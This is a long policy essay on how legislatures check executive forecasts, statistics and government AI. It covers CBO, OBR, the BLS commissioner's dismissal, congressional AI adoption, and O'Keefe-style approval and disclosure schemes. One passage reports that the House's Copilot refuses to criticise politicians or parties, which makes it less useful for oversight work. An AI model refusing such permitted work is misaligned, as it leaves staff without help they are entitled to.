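The two growth forecasts differ partly because they follow different conventions. The White House assumed that Congress would enact the president's policies and that deregulation, cheap energy and new factories would speed up growth. CBO always assumes that current law continues. But private forecasters can assume whatever they think likely, and those in the survey the White House cited expected growth of only about 2% a year. Econbrowser's *The Troika Economic Forecast under Vought-Miran-Bessent* (2026) points out that the White House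 had raised its forecast for 2026 from 3.2% to 3.5% since its previous update.

CBO and the administration may disagree about AI, among other things. CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while lower immigration slows the growth of the workforce. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) argues that gains from AI appear to be a significant part of the administration's 3% growth forecast. For AI alone to close the gap between the two forecasts, it would have to add about 1.3 points a year.

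Federal Reserve staff have found little sign of that so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. But they did most of their analysis in June 2026, and new technologies often take years to show up in productivity figures, so CBO's 0.1 could turn out to be much too low.

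CBO chief Swagel thought it would take economic growth of 5% to 6% to steady the debt, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought 3% would be enough (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

CBO's figures can be useful to Congress even if they are wrong. Members can see that most of a $7 trillion disagreement depends on one assumption, and can ask the administration to defend it. If they had only the White House's figures, they might not notice that the assumption was unusual.

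### Britain's shared forecast

The British government's official forecast comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body set up in 2010. Ministers decide policy, and the OBR judges its likely effect on the public finances.

The OBR has only a few dozen staff and relies heavily on departments. Officials at the tax authority and the welfare ministry run many of the detailed models, and the OBR questions their results, asks for changes and makes the final judgement. By law it has access to any government information it reasonably needs. It therefore sees the departments' models much more closely than CBO usually does, and sees a budget before parliament does. But it has to know what to ask for, and a 2024 review found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressures on that year's spending before the March budget.

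On September 6, 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng's first day as Chancellor, the OBR sent him a draft forecast and offered to update it for his plans. He didn't take up the offer. On September 23 he announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, with no independent estimate of their effect on borrowing. Government bond prices fell sharply, the pound reached a record low against the dollar, and on September 28 the Bank of England had to start buying bonds. Kwarteng lost his job on October 14, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts.

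The missing forecast was only one cause of the fall in bond prices. Investors would probably have disliked such large unfunded tax cuts anyway, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made the fall worse. A forecast might also have shown ministers the danger in time. Parliament could do little, since the government had a large majority and only the chancellor could commission the forecast, so most of the pressure on the government came from bond investors.

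Under a 2024 law, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) can publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces, without asking for a forecast, permanent measures that cost at least 1% of national income. The law doesn't help when a government asks for a forecast but leaves out some of the facts.

### Canada's lawsuit

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer publishes independent estimates, as CBO does. In 2012 the government announced yearly cuts of C$5.2 billion, and Kevin Page, the first to hold the post, asked departments which jobs and services they would lose. Many refused, and ministers argued that the request went beyond his mandate.

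Page asked the Federal Court to decide whether it did. In April 2013, a month after his term ended, the court dismissed the case because his questions were hypothetical. It rejected the government's claim that only parliament could settle such a dispute, so a later officer who challenged a specific refusal might have done better. But even a quick victory would have come after many of the cuts had begun.

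Canada's Parliament strengthened the office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2017 and gave it a wider right to information. If a department still refuses to provide information, the officer can report the refusal to the speakers of both houses or to a committee. The report may not lead to anything if the government has a loyal majority.

### When only the executive has the data

The US Congressional Budget Office, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility and Canada's Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer can challenge an estimate when they can see what went into it. That gets harder if the executive's estimate comes from an AI model trained on records they can't obtain.

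Suppose the White House connects tax, benefit and payment records and trains a model on them, which predicts that a new work requirement for a health programme would save $30 billion. CBO, using surveys and older data, predicts savings of $10 billion. The executive may have the better estimate because it has better data, or its staff may have tried several versions and reported the one they liked. In the 2027 budget, any member could compare 3.0% with 1.8%, but a trained model may have no single number like that to dispute.

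CBO's legal right to "estimates" might let it ask the agency to run the model on other cases, such as a weaker work requirement or a recession, but CBO would then depend on the agency to run them honestly. The British arrangement may work better here because the OBR already works with officials who run the models. However, it helps only if those officials understand why their model produces the results it does.

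Congress could refuse to use an agency's estimate unless CBO had the data and could test the model behind it. In the delegation model, a legislature that knew much less than the executive could still do better by deciding for itself, so CBO can know less than the executive as long as it knows enough to catch large errors.

Agencies can reasonably object to sharing more data with CBO because of its email breach. After the breach, the Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* called for an independent check of CBO's systems before the office took in more sensitive data.

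CBO is starting to use AI itself. Its 2027 budget request includes money for AI platforms, and it is still developing its rules for using them. Swagel told senators that CBO gets far more requests for estimates than it can meet and that he hoped AI would help it get "deeper into the backlog", according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). CBO publishes some of its models' code so that outsiders can check its methods. They could check less of its work if it relied on a commercial model that only the supplier could examine.

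### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

CBO, the White House and private forecasters all begin with largely the same official figures for output, jobs and prices. If one of those figures is wrong, all their forecasts may be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Some figures determine spending directly. Social Security pensions, which cost about $1.6 trillion a year, rise with a consumer price index, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point changes that cost by about $1.6 billion.

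On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed the numbers were rigged to make him and his party look bad, but gave no evidence.

Former commissioners, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, replied that a commissioner couldn't do this. Career staff collect and calculate the figures, and the commissioner sees them only once they are final. BLS revises its job figures because many employers answer its survey after it has published a first estimate. The charge also seems unlikely because officials who wanted to embarrass the president probably wouldn't have started by publishing figures for May and June that were too high.

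William Wiatrowski, a long-serving deputy, ran BLS for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, and withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed his second choice, the BLS economist Brett Matsumoto, 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). That morning BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

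Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data since the dismissal. BLS had reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation, none of which helped the president. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and BLS would announce it in advance. Economists who use the series could easily check that promise, because they would see any sudden unexplained change.

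### What the agencies could still measure in 2026

Lack of staff and money has done more measurable damage to official statistics than political interference. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected fewer prices for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. At the beginning of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant by one estimate, and most of the jobs it advertised were entry-level.

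The 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from surveying households, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025. This had never happened before. BLS also couldn't publish monthly inflation rates for October and November.

People are also less willing to answer government surveys. In the early 2010s, about nine in ten households answered the survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, but by 2025 fewer than seven in ten did. GAO's *Expert Views on the Federal Statistical System* (2025) describes falling response rates and rising collection costs as problems across the statistical agencies.

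Missing answers distort a survey most when the people who don't reply differ from those who do. Suppose 4% of the people who answer are unemployed, but 6% of those who don't. The survey's estimate is 4% however many people answer, but the true rate is 4.2% if 90% answer and almost 4.7% if only 67% do. Statisticians give more weight to groups that answer less often, which corrects some of the error, but they can't correct for differences they don't know about.

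Some existing data have also become harder to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* notes news reports from January 2025 that datasets had disappeared from the government's main data site.

### Weak points in the legal protections

A 2018 US law and a 2024 rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require departments to let their statistical agencies choose their own methods and decide what to publish and when. A separate OMB directive requires agencies to set release dates in advance and restricts what officials may say before a figure is released. These rules make it hard for a department head to hide an unfavorable figure without being noticed.

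The protections for official statistics do much less to protect the people who produce them. The commissioner of labour statistics has a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and the statute doesn't require the president to give a reason for removal. OMB, which reports to the president, wrote the 2024 rule and could start the process of changing it. The protections also don't guarantee an agency enough money to run its surveys.

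Career staff may be losing protection too. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which unions say would make them easier to fire. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told Mutikani she feared the administration would treat statisticians as policy staff because their numbers affect policy, even though their jobs don't involve making it. The administration has already disbanded outside boards that advised BLS and the Commerce Department on data.

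Congress could allow a president to remove a commissioner only for misconduct, although the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to such limits. It could, with less legal risk, require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress beforehand and give the agencies multi-year funding.

Britain's statistics authority reports to parliament instead of a minister, which better protects it from political pressure. It still depends on the public to answer surveys. In 2023 the response rate for Britain's main labour survey fell to about 17%, and in October the statistics office stopped publishing the usual estimates. For several months it filled the gap with experimental figures based partly on tax and benefit records.

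### Could private data or AI replace an official series?

Private companies already publish figures on jobs, wages and prices, often sooner than the government. The payroll company ADP, for instance, estimates employment from its clients' records. But its clients aren't a random sample of employers, so ADP uses an official count of jobs to adjust its results. If the official count became less accurate, ADP's estimate probably would too.

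A company can also stop sharing its data. ADP gave the Federal Reserve detailed payroll records for years, then stopped in 2025. An official agency can lose its funding, but Congress makes that decision in public.

AI can help fill smaller gaps in official statistics. A model trained on how online prices, tax receipts and payroll records usually move with an official series could estimate a missing month. In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics held public meetings on how to deal with its missing 2025 data. Any estimate for October 2025 will remain uncertain, because nobody can go back and ask households whether they were working then.

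Replacing a whole series is much riskier, because it ends the official figures that would show when the model is wrong. If the model underestimated inflation by 0.05 percentage points every month, nobody would notice in one month. But after a year its estimate of the price level would be about 0.6% too low, which would cut Social Security payments by nearly $10 billion a year. If the executive ran the model, it would also control a figure that Congress uses to judge the executive's performance.

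Private data are more useful as a check. In 2007 Argentina's government took control of the country's inflation statistics, which then showed much lower inflation than people saw in shops. The government later fined private economists who published their own estimates. From 2011 opposition members of Congress, protected by parliamentary immunity, published the average of those estimates. They reported inflation of 25.6% for 2012, while the official figure was 10.8%.

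## Can AI tools of its own make up a legislature's disadvantage?

Opposition members in Argentina could publish a rival inflation figure because private economists had already collected the prices. Legislators who want to check an executive usually have to do more of the work themselves, and many now use AI for it. How much this helps depends on what they lack, since oversight requires access to the executive's data, the ability to analyse it, and the power to act on the findings. AI clearly improves only the ability to analyse.

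### What legislatures use

| Legislature or office | Main tasks | Users | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Drafting, sorting mail, preparing hearing questions | About half of 6,000 Copilot licences in use | None published |
| US Senate | Drafting, summaries, research | A free licence for every employee, but no published count of users | None published |
| GAO | Searching audits, sorting public comments, extracting data from documents | Not published | None published |
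| Congressional Research Service | Summarising bills | Tests only | Under 3% of results met its standards |
| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Sorting bills and citizens' comments | No clear figure | Accuracy tests of some parts |
| Italy's Chamber of Deputies | Researching legislation, drafting amendments, answering the public | Prototypes in 2025 | No clear figure |

The House bought licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in 2025 and also lets staff use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a *Washington Post* article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that one aide writes appropriations amendments with Copilot and that his subcommittee used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and draft questions for members. People familiar with the House's operations told the Post that the House moved quickly partly to keep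 pace with the executive.

Committees do most of the formal oversight, but they have bought few AI subscriptions of their own. POPVOX, a civic-technology company, searched the House's published accounts and found about $157,000 of spending on identifiable AI tools in the 15 months to March 2026. Committees accounted for about $34,000 of it, less than a year's salary for one junior aide. The total leaves out Copilot, which the House buys centrally.

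New tools also reach staff slowly. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that approval often takes more than a year and that some suppliers never get an answer. She works for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff and wants Congress to fund an AI office of its own.

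In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use. Its version of Copilot can't search email or shared folders and works only with what a user puts into a prompt, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*.

GAO's tools are closer to oversight. As of March 2026, GAO listed ten uses of AI, five of them in operation. One searches the yearly audits that states, universities and charities must file if they spend enough federal money, and picks out recurring problems. Another turns scanned documents into tables that auditors can analyse. GAO had begun deploying a language model by January 2024, but more than two years later it still listed its generative AI tool for staff, a general chatbot, as a late-stage prototype. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has yet to develop ways of tracking what each use costs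 and achieves.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has been building a set of AI tools called Ulysses since 2018. Albuquerque and colleagues (2022) tested a program that picks out names, dates and laws in Brazilian bills, and it scored about 81% on a measure that penalizes both missed items and false ones. Italy's Chamber presented three prototypes in July 2025: one for its researchers, one that helps deputies write amendments, and a chatbot that tells citizens what deputies have done. Both chambers have mostly applied AI to their own paperwork and to dealing with the public, and neither project lets members see into ministries' systems.

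In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines for AI in parliaments. It advises parliaments to start with small, low-risk projects, train staff, protect data and keep people responsible for decisions. The advice is sensible, but it is not binding and mostly covers how a parliament should run its own tools.

### The Research Service's failed summaries

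The most discouraging result comes from the Congressional Research Service, which writes a summary of each bill and has a backlog of thousands. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

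Using AI to draft summaries can take longer than writing them by hand if too many drafts fail. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to write a summary and half an hour to check an AI draft, and has to write the summary from scratch if the draft fails. If a share *q* of drafts pass, each summary takes an average of 0.5 + 2(1 − *q*) hours. At a pass rate of 3%, that is 2.44 hours, which is slower than working without AI. The tool saves time only if more than a quarter of drafts pass, and at 60% the average falls to 1.3 hours.

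The 3% figure is probably weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Some of the tests were up to two years old, and the service plans to try ChatGPT, Claude and three other commercial products in fiscal year 2027. The figure also counts a draft as a failure if it fell short of what the service would publish, even if an analyst might have fixed it in ten minutes. Wilson argues that demanding perfect accuracy will leave expensive tools unused.

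Meanwhile the service is building a tool for an easier job. Donfried said in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* that it would identify the bills heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. If the tool ranks a few bills wrongly, an analyst can correct the list.

### Fewer people than in the 1980s

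Congress is adding these tools to a much smaller staff than it once had. House committees employed roughly 2,000 people in the 1980s. A new Republican majority cut committee staff by about a third in 1995, and the committees never regained most of the posts. GAO had more than 5,000 employees around 1990, and its 2026 budget pays for 3,353. According to Legis1, a news site that covers Congress, the Research Service has shrunk from more than 800 people to about 600, some 400 of them analysts and attorneys.

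Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators that GAO needs AI and other efficiencies to meet demand for its work with a smaller workforce. To make up for the loss of about a tenth of GAO's staff between 2024 and 2027, each remaining employee would have to do about four and a half extra hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week. That is more than twice the time that a State Department official claimed the department's chatbot saves. AI may therefore do little more than replace the auditors GAO has lost.

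Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, the office that would have been best placed to help it with AI. Congress created the office in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it. The office produced some 750 reports and had about 140 permanent staff when it closed.

Its best-known dispute with the executive was over President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office after studying classified material. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office refused after outside experts had reviewed it. Congress had all three things it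 needed: Carter had access to the secret studies, he could understand them, and members voted on the programme's money every year.

The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. They had promised to cut government and wanted to start with Congress's own budget, which included about $22 million a year for the office. Critics complained that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of its work, and that agency's science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 156 in September 2023.

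### Access, analysis and power to act

Better analysis helps a legislature more when it has more records to analyse. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 faulty decisions. Without AI, a committee's staff can find a fifth of the faults in the records they obtain, and with AI they can find nine-tenths. AI would help them find 700 more faults if they obtained the records of all 1,000 decisions, but only 70 more if they obtained the records of 100.

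| | Records of 10% of the decisions | Records of 50% of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 20 faults found | 100 faults found |
| Staff with AI | 90 faults found | 450 faults found |

With AI and few records, the committee finds slightly fewer faults than with many records and no AI. With no records it finds nothing, however good the software is. If the agency corrects a tenth of the faults the committee complains about, even the best result in the table leads to just 45 corrections.

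AI helps most with work like reading published documents. Agencies put out far more audits, contracts, spending files and draft rules than committee staff can read, and OpenOMB already flags suspicious apportionments automatically. An AI tool doesn't have to be very accurate for this work, because a person can check each document it flags. AI also makes it less effective for an agency to use the old delaying tactic of sending a committee 100,000 mostly irrelevant pages and expecting the staff to spend months on them.

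AI helps much less when a committee wants to know what an unpublished system decided. GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, 65 of which were too sensitive for the public list or exempt from it. Using AI to analyze that list would reveal nothing about those 65. The criminal investigators' tools weren't on the agency's internal list either. To learn whom such a tool had singled out and why, a committee would need the system's log, which AI could then help staff read.

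Producing more documents doesn't give legislators more power. In 2015 Roberto Calderoli, an Italian opposition senator, used software to generate 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president refused to consider nearly all of them. An American committee can draft a subpoena in minutes with AI, but the chair still has to issue it, and a court may have to enforce it.

### Why a small staff might gain more

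The Committee on House Administration was more hopeful in December 2024, suggesting that AI could make the "lean congressional branch" a match for the vast agencies it oversees. The obvious objection is that the agencies have AI too. If a committee has 20 staff, an agency has 20,000, and AI makes everyone five times as productive, the agency still does a thousand times as much work.

But a committee only has to finish particular checks, not match the agency's output. Suppose it would take 60 person-years to compare every grant an agency has made with the law that funded it. A committee staff of 20 couldn't finish that in a two-year Congress, even if they did nothing else. If AI cut the work to 12 person-years, they could. In the delegation model, too, a legislature didn't need to know as much as the executive.

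People with the least staff support may gain the most from AI. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. An agency with hundreds of specialists already had people to do that work.

The optimists' best argument is that AI can uncover some of what an executive withholds. Agencies leave traces in contracts, job advertisements, court filings and payment records, and a model can compare all of them. GAO relied on such public records when it ruled against FEMA. A committee with AI could try this for many programmes at once. It might notice, for instance, that an agency hired a company to screen claims a month before the agency's rejections doubled in the states where the company works.

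A pattern like this gives the committee a reason to ask, but it doesn't prove that the software caused the rejections. GAO's strategy rules out AI as a substitute for first-hand evidence. Courts prefer narrow requests, so a committee that can name the contract and the month is in a much better position than one that asks for everything. AI may therefore indirectly help with access. But the executive can respond by publishing less, as OMB did when it took down the apportionment database, and it has more reason to do so as outsiders get better at reading its data.

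### The same suppliers as the executive

Congress buys its AI from the same few companies as the agencies it oversees. If a committee checks an agency's decisions with the model that made them, the model may repeat its own mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects 2,000 claims. A model with different weaknesses might miss 10% of these errors, leaving 200 undiscovered, while the agency's own model might miss 80%, leaving 1,600. Committees can reduce this risk by using a second supplier's model and having people read a random sample of the decisions.

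The executive can also interfere with the supply of AI models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the administration imposed export controls that month that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators objected that the Commerce Department had relied on a rarely used power. The order wasn't aimed at Congress, but a similar one could cut off a committee's access to a model it had built its work around.

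The suppliers also have their own interests in what Congress does. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying and Anthropic nearly $1.6 million, according to Quartz (2026). Members would have trouble detecting a slight slant in a chatbot's answers on a question such as AI regulation, though the lobbying doesn't show that the answers are slanted. The House's Copilot also refuses to criticise politicians or parties. This may keep staff out of trouble, but it makes the tool less useful to them, because their job includes criticising a president's administration.

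### Mistakes and secrets

In summer 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted a summary of an amendment to the defence bill that still contained the words "Claude responded". The mistake caused only embarrassment. An invented fact in a hearing question would be worse, because the official being questioned could correct it and avoid the real issue. House rules bar staff from using AI to finalise legislation, but most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a time they had been enforced.

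For investigators using AI tools, a leak would do more harm than a clumsy summary. A committee's prompts could reveal whom it suspects and which official has been talking to it. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that, while investigating leaks in 2017 and 2018, the department had obtained phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 staff from service providers. Those records showed who had contacted whom, but a chatbot's history would also contain what its users wrote. Congress would probably argue that the Constitution protects its legislative work from such demands.

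The Research Service promises members that it will keep their questions confidential. Partly for that reason, its parent, the Library of Congress, has requested $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). AI tools are even harder to use for classified work. When the Senate approved chatbots for official use, a spokesperson for the Intelligence Committee's Democrats declined to discuss the committee's policy on them, citing security, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

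### Majority and minority

The majority party usually gets about two-thirds of a House committee's money for staff. Because an AI licence costs the same for either side, AI could narrow the gap in how much each side can read and draft, and an opposition with ten aides could examine all of a department's published contracts. AI wouldn't give the minority subpoena power, so the majority would keep its advantage in getting unpublished information. Governing parties would keep the same advantage in a parliament where they control the committees.

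AI use also differs by party. In a survey of policymakers reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats used AI every day, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats avoided it altogether. If congressional staff follow the same pattern, the Democrats who take over the committees in January 2027 will gain the power to demand records but have less practice than Republicans in using AI to read them.

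## Should a legislature approve government AI in advance or have access built in?

Better software helps a committee read records, but it doesn't obtain them or stop an agency from acting. Some reformers would therefore require agencies to get Congress's consent before using a powerful AI system. This goes further than the notice Ashley Deeks proposed for national security AI. Others would build Congress's access into the system.

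### O'Keefe's approval scheme

O'Keefe sets out the fullest version of advance approval:

1. Congress lists "protected use cases", where abuse would endanger the constitutional order and courts could do little afterwards. Candidates include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
2. A statute bans AI in those uses unless another statute allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act already works this way for regular troops enforcing domestic law.
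3. The statute exempts narrow AI systems, as well as testing and development.
4. To deploy anything else, the president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its test results, its safeguards and who may use it for what.
5. After negotiations, Congress passes an ordinary law approving that deployment, with conditions. The ban still covers every other system.

Officials who willfully broke the ban and suppliers who willfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, but nobody appears ever to have been convicted under that Act, and the prosecutors answer to the president. The threat might work better on suppliers, because their lawyers also have to consider what the next administration might do.

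O'Keefe mainly compares approving AI systems to confirming senior officials. The Senate votes on cabinet secretaries but not on most of their staff, because confirming everyone would leave time for little else. He argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of secretary. He also thinks Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can write rules for all of them, just as senators can question a nominee about past conduct even though they have never defined good character in a statute.

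An AI system is easier to judge than a nominee in one respect, because Congress can test it on thousands of cases before voting. But the supplier can replace the model a month after the vote.

The exemption for narrow systems leaves out a lot of government AI. O'Keefe reasons that they are unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. The Australian, Dutch and Michigan benefit systems would all probably have counted as narrow, and benefits aren't among his suggested uses either. His scheme is meant to prevent political repression and would do little about careless administration on a large scale.

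### One system, from prototype to law

Suppose the FBI wants an AI system that reads tax, bank and travel records and picks people to investigate for fraud. Congress has already listed criminal investigation as a protected use, so the bureau can build and test the system but not deploy it. O'Keefe would give agencies a generous budget for this stage, partly so that companies take part despite the risk of refusal.

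The bureau tests its prototype on closed cases and asks congressional staff what else they want to see. The staff ask the bureau to run 10,000 files twice, changing only which party each person gave money to. The system flags 150 people when the money went to the president's party and 210 when it went to the other party. The bureau removes the donation records, and the staff then compare real donors to each party who have similar finances, in case the system can still infer people's politics from where they live.

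Congress might then approve the system for fraud cases only, at three field offices, for two years. The law could let the bureau fix security flaws but require a new vote before the bureau added another data source. It could also make the bureau keep records of the people the system passed over and end the approval if the bureau missed a required report.

The bureau could avoid these requirements by calling the system a test for years while passing its results to agents. O'Keefe considers defining testing a manageable drafting problem. The law could, for example, forbid agents to open an investigation because of a test result. An agency could also describe a general-purpose model as narrow, much as agencies have argued that an AI output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

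### A research office with two staffs

Members would need help to judge such proposals, so O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office. Unlike the old Office of Technology Assessment, which had one staff for both parties, it would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared non-partisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share.

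Some staff would have security clearances, and members could try prototypes on the office's secure computers. The office would run some tests itself but rely heavily on tests run by others, so it would need experts who can tell a good test from a bad one. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on executive bodies for this.

Separate staffs would give each party advisers it trusts, which might make the office harder to abolish. They could also produce rival findings. In the FBI example, both staffs might accept the figures of 150 and 210 and still disagree about whether the difference shows bias. It would help if the shared experts ran the tests and the party staffs only interpreted the results.

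### Access built into the system

The table compares Rozenshtein's idea of an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, to the designs for automatic disclosure that O'Keefe and colleagues raised. It also includes protected logs, which would make the other designs more trustworthy.

| Design | What Congress would learn | Who could switch it off | Nearest existing thing |
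|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reports to committees | Uses, errors and changes as they happen | The agency running the system | Notices that officials write |
| Protected logs | Whether anyone has altered the records | The agency, though GAO would notice | Tamper-evident logs of website certificates |
| Automatic answers to subpoenas | Records that match the demand | The agency, or a president claiming privilege | Apparently none |
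| Automatic reports of suspected illegality | Possible lawbreaking that no employee has reported | Whoever trains or instructs the model | Human whistleblowers |
| Audits that protect secrets | Test results without the underlying files | The agency, by refusing to run the audit | Secure centres where researchers analyse census records |
| Inspector general for AI | Findings from inside agencies, including on secret systems | The president, by dismissing the inspector | Inspectors general at most large agencies |

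A protected log relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who rewrites an old entry changes every later hash. An agency could send GAO the latest hash each night. The 64-character hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but if GAO later obtained the log, it could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the entries. Estonia has used a similar method to protect government registries since 2012.

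A hash can't show that an entry was true when the system made it, or that the system recorded everything. If an agency destroyed the whole log, GAO could prove that it had existed but not recover it. A full copy at GAO would make recovery possible, but it would be a second store of sensitive data to protect.

Protected logs would also help GAO audit secret systems. GAO could write an audit program for the agency to run inside its own network, and only an agreed result, such as the error rate in each region, would leave the network. GAO could use the hashes to check that the agency had run the program on the original log.

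A model that reported suspected crimes to Congress would probably raise many false alarms, because it would be looking for rare events. If 100 decisions in a million broke the law, and the model caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand lawful decisions, more than nine in ten of its reports would be wrong. An administration could then easily dismiss the correct reports along with the false ones.

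Officials can also intercept a report on its way to Congress. In 2019, the intelligence inspector general found a whistleblower's complaint about Ukraine credible and urgent. The law gave the acting intelligence director seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, but he held it back for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. An automatic report would avoid this only if it went straight to the committees.

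An inspector general works inside the executive, so they can get access more easily but are also easier to dismiss. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Rozenshtein warns that inspectors may also grow too close to the agencies they oversee.

### What the Constitution allows

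Congress can't simply let a committee veto an AI system. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) arose after the House overturned the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through a bill that passes both chambers and goes to the president. O'Keefe's scheme meets this requirement because Congress would approve each system by ordinary law.

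Under O'Keefe's default ban, a system stays off if Congress does nothing, which gives Congress an advantage it lacks elsewhere. A major arms sale, for example, goes ahead unless Congress blocks it. Before *Chadha*, the two chambers could do that without the president's agreement. They now need a resolution that the president can veto, and they have never blocked a sale that way.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what Congress's own offices may do. The Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General dictate automatic budget cuts, because Congress can't give an officer it can remove the power to execute laws. GAO or the new research office could hold hashes, test systems and advise members, but it probably couldn't control a switch that shuts down an agency's system.

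A president might also argue that Congress can't take away a tool for choosing whom to investigate. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court described decisions about investigation and prosecution as belonging exclusively to the executive. But Congress has long regulated how investigators work. The Wiretap Act of 1968 generally requires investigators to get a court order before listening to calls. Limits on battlefield AI would be harder to defend, because the president would invoke his powers as commander in chief.

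Automatic disclosure would also give the president no chance to claim executive privilege before the records left the executive branch. Congress could allow ten days for objections to specific entries, which would make the design easier to defend in court. But an administration could object to every entry, and the committee would then face the usual years of litigation.

A live feed would also be a security risk. A leak from the FBI system could warn suspects, and foreign spies would have good reason to attack whatever computers received the data. The break-in to CBO's email shows that congressional offices are vulnerable. Monthly totals and hashes would reveal much less, so they seem a better place to start.

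### The veto, delay and loyal majorities

The president could veto the original ban. Rozenshtein finds a veto-proof majority very hard to imagine, and he warns that a president could read the law narrowly or classify the systems it covers. Congress could delay the ban until after the next presidential election, so that neither party knows when it votes whose president the ban will bind. Presidents occasionally sign limits on themselves when they are weak, as Nixon did with the Impoundment Control Act less than a month before he resigned.

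Requiring a vote could also shut down useful systems. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. It had expired more than two months before August 20, 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). Brown writes in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* (2026) that the debate over renewing it got caught up in political gridlock. An AI approval with an expiry date could lapse the same way, even if both parties wanted the system.

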